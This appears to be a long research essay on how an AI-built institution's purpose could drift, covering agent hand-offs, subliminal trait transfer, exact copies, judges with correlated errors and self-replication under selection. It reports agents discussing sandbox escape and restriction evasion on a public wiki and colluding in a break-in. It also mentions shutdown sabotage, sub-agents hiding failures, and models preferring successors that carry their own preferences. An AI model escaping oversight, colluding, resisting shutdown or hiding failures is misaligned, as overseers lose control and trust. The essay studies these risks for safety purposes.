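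In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini's record included 32 steps spent on a temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the goal and invested new money correctly, but they kept the shares GPT-4o-mini had bought. A new manager at the water trust might similarly announce a fresh start but leave her predecessor's contracts in place.

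In another test, of whether agents can be corrected, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context, to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Sonnet mostly did too. A founder who fixes a misstated goal in the prompt therefore can't assume that the agent will follow the new wording while the record of its earlier actions is still in its context.

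How often a model followed the system prompt when a user's message openly contradicted it did not predict whether the model would drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user but resisted drift better than Qwen in several tests.

Menon and colleagues then moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and the deaths of critical patients pushed the agents to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs placed in the wrong order. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a score of 0.25.

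Most of the newer models kept to the goal here too, although less steadily than in the trading simulation. They also recovered much better after reading GPT-4o-mini's record. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted much when the record showed drift under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully when it showed GPT-4o-mini following a temporary goal. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. Models may also be predisposed to put certain patients first. Each test had only five runs in the emergency room and ten in the trading simulation, so the ranking of models is less certain than the main finding that a reliable agent can inherit drift by reading a record of it.

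### Failures that the delegating agent never hears about

Delegation to a sub-agent avoids a long record, because the sub-agent starts with an empty context and returns only its answer. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested the drawbacks by asking four models to look up simple facts online, such as the publication years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent did all the searching. In another, an orchestrator had to give each item to a sub-agent running on the same model. In a third, the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate.

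For facts that predated the models' training, an average of 77% of answers were correct with or without forced delegation. For newer facts, single agents got 75% right, compared with 66% under forced delegation and 64% under optional delegation. The effect varied a good deal between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures fell from 89% to 35% under forced delegation, while the smallest model, from the Qwen family, did better with forced delegation in six of eight conditions.

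Part of the difference came from failures that sub-agents did not report. Websites often block automated visitors. A single agent could see that it was blocked and try another source, and it still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly. Under delegation, the figure was 52% to 54%. In one case, an orchestrator told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The sub-agent did not mention this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that the site also blocked. Stojanovska and colleagues instructed sub-agents to report such failures, but the gains were limited.

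The orchestrators also changed the question. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015, so the error was in the instruction. The chain formula counts only what a hand-off loses, so it leaves out false additions like this one. The planners in *AppSci-Bench* made the opposite mistake when they left out a field name that the coding agent needed.

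These errors concerned facts rather than purposes, but the same gap could affect the town's water. Suppose the monitoring agent asks a sub-agent to confirm that the lead tests are up to date, but the laboratory's website is down. If the sub-agent answers from last year's results without mentioning the failure, the monitoring agent will report no problem. A human engineer might also keep quiet about a failed check, but the manager could run into her in the corridor and ask how it went.

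### Traits that pass through training data

A founder that trains a successor gives it data rather than a text, and the successor's weights change to fit the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can transmit traits that nobody can see in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

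One proposed explanation is that the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that a student trained on such numbers learns the same shift. The shift transfers best when teacher and student started as the same model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models.

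The effect also depends on the training method and the prompt. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one setting, a student that had learned to favor wolves named them in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but they used a training service whose methods OpenAI doesn't publish, so it isn't clear whether LoRA explains every case. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews follow-up work that found hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing, so reading the data more carefully may not help.

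In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues extended the experiment to ten generations. They trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, and used that copy's numbers to train the next. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first student in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. Each step after the first lost about 10% of the remaining rate. If every step had lost as large a share as the first, the tenth student would have mentioned owls in only 0.3% of answers. Vo and colleagues had picked two of their three lineages because those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so other lineages might fade faster.

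Without a system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait on every question. A founder who tested a successor under the wrong prompt would conclude that an unwanted trait was gone. The slow fading also weakens traits the founder wants to keep. If the first monitoring agent had a habit of checking kitchen taps and passed it on only this way, its tenth successor would show the habit about a fifth of the time.

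### Successors that drift further each time

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or cynicism about people, and trained each generation on its predecessor's writing. Most traits faded or held steady. When every generation started again from the original model, traits rarely grew. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed growth, and growth usually came with a loss of coherence. Traits grew reliably only when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's.

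A harmful disposition can also grow from training data that looks safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, took models that refused or safely answered all of 20 harmful requests. They added a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", to each request and trained each model to respond without the cue as it would have with it. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. The models did no worse at mathematics, so an ordinary check of their abilities would have missed the change.

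Compliance still rose to as much as 64% when a simulated user responded to the refusals with approval. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect, although the researchers could find harmless requests that did. For the same thing to happen in an institution, each new generation of staff would have to behave worse after being trained on its predecessors' good conduct, which is hard to imagine.

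A model that designs its successor might also deliberately preserve its own dispositions. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five open models to choose how to set up a more capable successor. In 96% of answers, the models chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on statements about what "I" refers to, none of which mentioned wishes or plans. Versions that learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers.

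A further question, without the option of handing the successor to the operator, was whether a successor should have the model's own preferences or different ones. The original models, before any such training, chose their own in about 98% of answers. These choices were forced and hypothetical, and no model trained anything. But they suggest that a founding system could pass on its preferences very faithfully while losing the purpose its client gave it.

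*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats whether goals survive long sequences of such updates as an open question. One sensible precaution is to compare each successor with the first model instead of its immediate predecessor, as *SAHOO* (2026) does. Suppose each generation moves two points from the previous one on some measure of conduct, always in the same direction, and an alarm sounds at five points. Comparing each generation with the previous one would never trigger the alarm, even though the tenth successor would be 20 points from the first model, while comparing each with the first model would trigger it at the third successor.

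### Which losses disappear and which appear

Agents mostly avoid forgetting the founder's purpose as long as the founder's exact words stay in their context. They also mostly avoid the slow replacement of people who knew the founder, because a model with unchanged weights doesn't bring in a new generation's values, and its owner can restore an earlier saved state. But when a vendor replaces the model, every agent running on it changes at once. Handovers are also more limited. A trust's engineer can spend a month with her replacement and answer questions afterwards, whereas a sub-agent usually stops when it returns its answer, and whatever it left out may never come up again.

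Drift through hand-offs is therefore less likely than in an institution when one capable agent works from the original instruction and a sound record. The newer models' steadiness over 30 steps supports this, though 30 steps is short compared with the life of a trust. This judgment would reverse if the record contained conduct that had already gone wrong, because an agent that reads everything its predecessor did may carry on doing it. Drift is more likely than in an institution when the purpose passes through repeated summaries, a weaker agent's record, sub-agents that return only answers, or successive rounds of training on a predecessor's output. That judgment would reverse if every agent received the founder's original words and reliably reported its failures, and if each successor started from the same trusted model and had to match the first one's conduct under realistic prompts.

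## Exact copies, resets and shared faults

A founder can copy an AI model exactly, which isn't possible with a water trust, so every successor can start from the same trusted model. The founder can also preserve an agent, test it before use and go back to an earlier version if it strays. But the copies share the same weaknesses, so they may all go wrong together.

### Why nobody can copy a firm exactly

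Suppose a neighboring town wants its own water trust. Its council can photocopy the deed, the accounts and the maintenance manual in an afternoon, but it can't copy the engineer's ability to hear when a pump is about to fail. That ability is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it all down. The council also can't copy the manager, whom contractors trust enough to come out at night, or the local custom of reporting leaks the same day.

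Restaurant chains face this problem whenever they open a branch. *Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) divides the work into two phases. A company first explores, refining its way of doing business until it works. It then holds the model steady and copies it on a large scale, using a successful branch as the template. Ideally, the company would also know which features are worth copying, how to reproduce them and where they will work. Winter and Szulanski call this knowledge the "Arrow core". It is hard to get, because a branch may be doing well thanks to its recipes, its manager or its location.

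*Replicating Organizational Knowledge* (Baden-Fuller and Winter, 2005) compares two ways of passing on know-how. A teacher can explain the principles, or can tell the learner to copy an example exactly without asking why. A manual can support either method, but the paper concludes that it is rarely if ever enough by itself. Researchers disagree about how exact a copy should be. According to *Reproducing Knowledge*, by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, the long-standing belief is that a new branch should adapt to its surroundings, but some argue that precise copying works better.

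An institution can copy a practice successfully and still lose it later. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited Indian weaving firms nine years after an experiment in which consultants had introduced better management practices at randomly chosen plants. *Do Management Interventions Last?* reports that those plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still well ahead of the control group. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had reached other firms. Managers leaving and directors having too little time were two of the most common explanations for the losses. The study covered practices rather than purposes, but a trust's habit of testing kitchen taps is also a practice, and it could end when the engineer who started it leaves.

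A built agent is much easier to copy than a human-founded institution. If the neighboring town copies the monitoring agent's weights, context, code and settings, the new agent starts in exactly the same state as the original. Skills that nobody could write down are copied with the weights. The copy may still be a poor fit for its new town. If the first town takes its water from a river and the second from a well, the copied records will be full of advice about farm runoff and contain nothing about arsenic. Someone has to tell the copy that its records describe another town.

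### Storing a purpose for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Finnveden and colleagues don't predict that anyone will do so. Their argument depends on developers first learning to give AI systems the goals they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues think is achievable with enough time and effort.

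A written deed records only a few of its founder's views. The Bible, for example, contains too little for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought of technologies they never imagined. A stored mind could answer new questions. The benefactor could spend weeks discussing droughts, lead pipes and water tankers with an AI system, and her trustees could consult that system after her death.

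A computer needs only a few extra copies of the data to protect such a system from damage. Suppose each binary digit in a stored copy has a 1% chance of flipping, far higher than in real hardware. If the computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, a given digit is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies, about 0.001%. The computer can then repair the damaged copies, so errors don't build up from year to year. The same method works for calculations, where several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion would roughly double it.

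This arithmetic works only if the errors are independent. A fire at a data center would damage every copy there, so Finnveden and colleagues propose spreading copies across the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy them all.

### Changes that come from learning

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly but, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, it does not prevent changes that arise when everything is working as it should. An agent has to learn about the world to do its job. If its values are mixed in with its knowledge and habits, as people's seem to be, some of what it learns may change its values. The concepts in its goal can also shift. After reading thousands of reports from other water companies, the monitoring agent might come to treat "safe" as meaning "no worse than average", even though its memory contained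 no errors.

The simplest remedy is to reset the agent to a tested state before it has changed much. Prompted models are already close to this, because ordinary use doesn't change their weights and each session can start with a fresh context. But if the town restarts its monitoring agent every Monday, the agent will forget that one sensor reads high after rain. Keeping notes would avoid this, but the notes may bring the drift back, just as some reliable models drifted after reading another agent's record. Finnveden and colleagues add that resetting human minds this way would be a serious wrong, and that the same might be true of some AI systems.

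For difficult decisions, they would start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. In the drought, a copy of the system that had talked to the benefactor could decide whether "upkeep" covers tankers. Its answer might depend on the order in which it receives the evidence, so the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the result. A built agent could then get advice on its instructions, as trustees can from the Charity Commission, although the adviser would not be independent of the founder.

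Besides running an agent through simulated droughts, a founder could use copies to test how learning affects it. Before all its agents read a new report, an institution could show it to a few copies and check whether their goals changed. Copies with less experience could also supervise those with more. For example, a research agent might spend months on a new treatment process while a copy that had spent much less time on it approved or rejected each design. The supervisor wouldn't understand every choice, but it could probably stop a catastrophic one, and it would have had less exposure to whatever might have changed the researcher. Human institutions, by contrast, usually put long-serving staff in charge, the people who have had the most time to drift.

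Some situations are too long or expensive to simulate, so an agent could behave well in every test but badly in those situations. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the agent closely whenever it meets one, or inspecting its internal workings, which interpretability researchers can't yet do reliably. They also expect the testers to be at least as capable as the agent, so that they would notice anything that gave the test away. That assumption fails when a founder builds a successor more capable than itself. For that case, they propose making each successor only slightly more capable and having several testers examine each of its decisions.

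They conclude that an institution could more likely than not eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to, though they can't rule out every source. As a last resort, it could avoid any information or line of thought that might change its values. This would keep the institution stable, but it would also preserve any errors in how its goals were specified. For example, trustees who refused to learn anything new about water would never find out about the lead in the pipes.

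### Would copies share their aims?

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered whether copies of an emulation would be loyal to one another. Emulations are hypothetical programs that reproduce the behavior of a particular person's brain. He expected competition to favor "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

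Shulman argued that an owner could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output several times over, but emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Groups of emulations that accepted deletion would therefore have an advantage. If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid everyone else.

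Deletion would also keep the group's aims stable. Testers could examine one saved emulation exhaustively, make any number of copies with the same loyalties, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed it. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with these copies. Shulman recognized that the government might use them to defend a democratic constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

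The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He observed that successful groups tend to share values closely on a small scale, as in a team, but much less on a large scale, as in a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, which may change their values. Shulman's argument seemed to Hanson to treat values as a small file that every part of a mind could share with little effort. He doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a mind, and thought that finding and removing differences might take a lot of effort.

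Using only brief copies of a single emulation would avoid this problem but sacrifice specialization. Suppose one copy spends a year on water chemistry and another on contracts. What they have learned may be hard to merge into one mind, and an all-rounder would probably be worse at both jobs. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains from cooperation more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. He conceded that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would coordinate a bit better.

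Some of Shulman's premises fit language models better than emulations. Copying a model is routine, and people end its sessions without asking for its consent. Models don't get tired, but they work worse as their contexts fill, so a fresh copy can still have an advantage. Emulations would inherit human self-interest, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that copies of one person could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. They expect newly designed AI systems to allow more control over goals. But training could still give a model self-interested aims, and the experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown are a reason not to assume that every copy would accept deletion.

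Hanson's main objection is weaker for prompted copies than for emulations. When a founder gives prompted copies different jobs, their weights stay the same and they differ in their contexts, which the founder can read, combine or delete. The objection applies more fully to copies that are trained further for different jobs, because that training changes their weights. Even copies with identical weights can work against each other, as some did in the simulated consultancy. Hanson's alternative doesn't suit today's agents well, because they own nothing and can't make contracts of their own.

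### Unplanned cooperation on an old wiki

In 2026, OpenAI's agents provided some evidence that separate instances may cooperate without anyone planning it. Starting in May, they used a largely dormant German wiki for programmers as a message board. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), they posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they had given themselves. They traded test answers and advice on avoiding restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the messages, said it was extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted this (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026).

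Correction was slow. A human moderator noticed the pages on June 2 and cleaned them up, but a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison shows about 13,000 more edits in the week from June 16. The moderator could delete pages, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. The activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI shut them down, and resumed briefly in July. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after journalists reported it in September, and classed it as misalignment. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026), although much of this is unconfirmed and most of the new sites have no known link to any company.

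The separate break-in at Hugging Face offers closer evidence on self-sacrifice. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying it and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Moody (2026) quotes Cotra on what surprised her in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another formed large teams, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. Progress often depended on individual agents risking failure at their own tasks so that the group could learn. Agents pressed one another to take these risks, and several volunteers ended their runs early.

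This looks much like the behavior Shulman predicted, and it happened without contracts or property. But the agents were doing similar tests and could all use the same answers, as students might, so the incidents don't show that being copies made them cooperate. They also barely test Hanson's objection, which concerns copies doing different jobs. For a founder, it matters more that the agents shared the aim of beating the tests, while OpenAI wanted to measure their abilities. Agents can be loyal to a group without being faithful to its founder, so a copy appointed to supervise other copies might join them instead of reporting them.

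### Five judges with the same fault

Even copies that report honestly may make poor checks on one another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a majority vote among many AI systems could eliminate random drift. Suppose five agents judge whether a water sample is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

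or about 0.86%. If the five are copies with the same fault, they are all wrong about the same samples, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The four extra judges add nothing, but their agreement could easily persuade the council that the water is safe.

Real groups usually fall in between. Suppose a shared fault misleads all five agents on 5% of samples, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring its total error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong on about 5.1% of samples. Adding more agents of the same kind could remove the extra 0.1 percentage points, but not the 5% caused by the shared fault.

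To measure how independent real models are, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using

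k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. As the number of judges grows, the value approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli estimates that human panels were about twice as independent, but this comparison is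 rough because the correct answers came from the same pool of people.

Other measurements also find shared errors, though the size of the effect varies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

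Better models may not solve the problem of shared faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A founder who replaces five weak AI judges with five strong ones should get fewer mistakes, but the judges may be more likely to share those that remain.

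Shared errors also weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the less accurate models scored too high because their wrong answers were marked correct if they matched the marking model's own. Similarly, a monitoring agent that misunderstood "safe" might get full marks from a copy with the same misunderstanding.

Most of these studies compare different models, so they probably understate the problem for copies of one model. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single model's answers varied little even when researchers changed the prompt or the randomness setting. None of the studies measured loyalty to a founder's purpose. Models might share fewer errors about that than about sentences or forecasts, but a founder would need evidence of this before relying on a vote.

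Identical agents become an advantage once someone finds the fault. If a chemist in one town discovers that the monitoring agent misreads a sensor, the vendor can correct every copy, perhaps the same day. By contrast, Bloom and colleagues found that few improvements had spread between weaving firms in nine years.

### When copying keeps an agent faithful

Copying and resetting an agent makes it less likely to drift than a human institution if the agent's job changes slowly and the founder has tested the starting state well. The founder can then restore that state before experience has changed the agent much, whereas a trust can't return its staff to how they were on their first day. The agent would be more likely to drift than the institution if the job required so much learning that frequent resets were impractical, if notes carried the drift into each fresh copy, or if faster-spreading variants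 gradually replaced the tested version.

Drift from a shared fault is more likely to spread and last among copies of one agent than among a varied staff, because all the copies can stray in the same new situation and none may notice. It would be less likely to spread and last than among a varied staff if people, simple instruments or models shown to make different errors checked the copies, and if the owner could then repair every copy at once.

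## Self-replication and selection

An agent can drift when its weights, context or surroundings change. A population of agents can also drift while every agent keeps its original aims, because agents with some aims leave more copies than agents with others.

Suppose a water company runs ten monitoring agents that may start copies of themselves when there is more work. All ten should stop copying once the work is covered, but an installer left that rule out of two agents' prompts. Those two leave three copies each, and the other eight leave two each. In one generation, the share of agents without the rule rises from 20% to 27%, although no agent's aims have changed.

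### Two ways for an average to change

The geneticist George Price published a general formula for such changes in 1970. It can be written as

change in average z = Cov(v, z) + E(v × d).

Here z is a trait, v is the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the average number, and d is the trait's value in an agent's copies minus its value in the agent. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over all agents.

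The first term measures selection, which raises the trait's average when agents with more of it leave more copies. The second measures how copies differ from the agents that made them, with more weight on agents that leave many copies.

In the water company, z is 1 for an agent without the stop rule and 0 for an agent with it. The first term is 0.073, which raises the share of agents without the rule from 20% to 27.3%. The second term is zero because the copies are exact. If careless summaries had also removed the rule from two of the 16 copies of agents that had it, the second term would be 0.091 and the share would reach 36.4%. Losses in hand-offs and in successive rounds of training count toward the second term, but the first can cause drift even when every hand-off is perfect.

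Because v measures each agent against the average, a trait that helps every agent equally does not spread, however useful it is. If one agent's habit of testing kitchen taps led the town to pay for more agents of every kind, for example, the share of agents with that habit would not rise.

### Why firms barely evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky uses the first term to ask how much selection firms undergo. He is responding to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics.

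Firms compete, go bankrupt and sometimes found other firms. But much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, and a firm can't copy its leaders into the firms it founds. If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth is left after four generations. DNA, by contrast, picks up about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations and still be intact when a later gene comes to depend on it.

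Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors are more competent than average. Yudkowsky compares this to the survival of stars. Stars that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but the ones that last don't pass their longevity on to new stars. He credits the complex features of firms mainly to the people who designed them.

On his account, selection produces complex adaptations only if all of these conditions hold through many rounds:

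- There are things that make copies of themselves.
- Their characteristics vary substantially.
- Some leave substantially more copies than others.
- The link between the characteristics and the number of copies persists.
- Copies inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New copies often replace a significant part of the population.

Firms fall short most clearly on accurate inheritance. They have also had little time to evolve, at most ten generations by Yudkowsky's estimate. Commenters objected that firms pass on staff, software and methods without founding new firms. One cited Eric Beinhocker's view that selection acts on business plans, not on the firms that follow them. Another doubted that people could copy a plan accurately enough, because the same idea differs so much from one mind to the next.

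Franchises partly solve that problem, because the franchisor writes the plan down and trains each branch to follow it. Suppose a franchisor has 200 branches running small waterworks, and 20 of them save money by not testing kitchen taps. If it opens 20 branches a year and models them all on those 20, the share of branches that skip the tests rises from 10% to 18% in one year and 25% in two, even though no branch manager has changed anything. But the franchisor, rather than the branches, decides which ones to copy, and it can rewrite the manual once somebody notices why those branches are so profitable. Agents that copy themselves have no such oversight unless their founder provides it.

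### One agent in 10,000

A complex adaptation takes many rounds of selection to build, but a restraint may be lost in only one. A reader replying to Yudkowsky gave the example of tiny self-copying machines with a circuit that shuts replication off. If a mutation disables the circuit in one machine, its descendants can multiply without any further improvement. The reply is correct, and it matters a good deal for agents built by AI systems, because their limits may be a single line in a prompt.

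Suppose 10,000 agents monitor water pipes across a country. Each runs for a day and starts its own replacements, and the available computing power keeps the total at 10,000. One agent ignores the stop rule and so leaves 10% more copies per generation than the others, as do its descendants. After n generations, the share that ignore the rule is

1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 9,999).

The share is 0.17% after 30 days and just under 1% after 48. It passes 50% after 97 days and reaches 99% after 145. An auditor who examined 100 agents at random after six weeks would have a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong.

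The time this takes depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With a 1% advantage, the same change would take about two and a half years. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds while its rivals take 1,000. If the faster machines started as one in 10,000, they would need about 42,000 years to make up half the population.

A lone variant may also die out by chance. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb from biology is that a beneficial mutation's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage, which gives roughly 20% here. Agents that copy themselves on a fixed schedule might depend less on luck than animals do. Luck also matters less in large populations. If a million agents included 100 such variants, each with a 20% chance, at least one would almost certainly survive.

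The example also assumes that new copies replace old ones. If the 10,000 agents instead doubled every generation, they would fill ten billion devices in about 20 generations. At that point, fewer than 0.1% of them would ignore the rule, and if the copies then ran indefinitely, that share would not change. One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* expects self-copying AI "personalities" to almost immediately fill any niche that can support them. Once the niche was full, selection would continue only as copies failed or people removed them.

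### Exact copying, notes and resets

If all 10,000 agents follow the stop rule and copy themselves exactly, z is the same for every agent, so the covariance is zero. The share of agents that ignore the rule then stays at zero no matter how quickly agents are replaced. Exact copying can prevent evolution, as poor copying does among firms.

Yudkowsky describes a proposal to encrypt a machine's instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. A damaged copy would then fail instead of becoming a variant. A reader asked whether a simpler error check would do. Another answered that a machine might still work after its error check broke, but not if it couldn't decrypt its instructions. For software agents, the water company could use a separate program that blocks any agent from starting if its weights or prompt differ from an approved original, and keep that original in error-correcting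 storage.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) likewise concludes that a model that copies its own weight file can replicate but can't evolve. To study evolution, Hintze used very small models that each produced a text used to train the next, so errors in the text acted as mutations. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. Hintze then added a passage that had no effect on how the model worked. One mutation in that passage survived, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

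Selection improved these small models. When it acted on only part of the text, that part adapted and the rest changed at random, which suggests that a founder's purpose could be lost if selection doesn't act on it. For example, if agents survive by winning repair contracts, an instruction to test kitchen taps doesn't help them leave more copies, so nothing removes the copies that have lost the instruction. The models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, so they were very different from today's agents. Hintze considers it technically and economically infeasible for now that large models could reproduce by teaching their offspring.

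Selection may favor accurate copying. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower mutation rates, and Hintze notes that a language model, unlike any organism, could lower its own rate to zero. One of Yudkowsky's readers expected designers to give up exact copying instead, because machines that can't change can't adapt to new threats. A founder who cares about fidelity should accept that the machines can't adapt on their own, and have people approve each update.

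Agents with identical weights can still differ. Yudkowsky expects that assembly errors passed from one machine to the next, despite unchanged encrypted instructions, would have little effect on how fast the machines reproduce. An agent's notes could have a much larger effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a test in which small models left notes for later copies. The first generation completed one setup task 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%. Passing on what earlier copies learned belongs to the second term of Price's equation. But if some lineages write better notes about copying than others, selection can also act on that variation.

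Resets can keep such variants rare. Suppose the water company replaces all 10,000 agents with the tested version every 30 days, and one faulty agent appears at the start of each cycle. The faulty share never gets above 0.2%. This works only if the reset reaches every agent, including its notes. If the company instead orders its agents to shut down, 9,999 may comply while the faulty one keeps running. The faulty share then jumps from 0.01% to 100%, and every later copy descends from that agent. The company therefore needs a way to cut off the agents' computing power without their cooperation.

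### Natural selection or breeding?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" that AI systems are already subject to natural selection. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, explains the argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, later versions inherit from earlier ones, and only some survive in the market. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies and governments hand more decisions to the most effective agents. He thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

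Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a marginal case of natural selection. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet most breeds are friendly because breeders selected against aggression. Biologists call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release.

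Boudry also denies that fierce competition between companies must produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. He does agree with Hendrycks that if people let superintelligent systems compete and reproduce in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive, those systems might well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

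This is a good reply to Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, at least for models that companies train and release, but the same behavior could arise in other ways. Friederich and Boudry set instrumental convergence aside in the preprint of their paper, so they do not address an agent that keeps itself running to complete its task.

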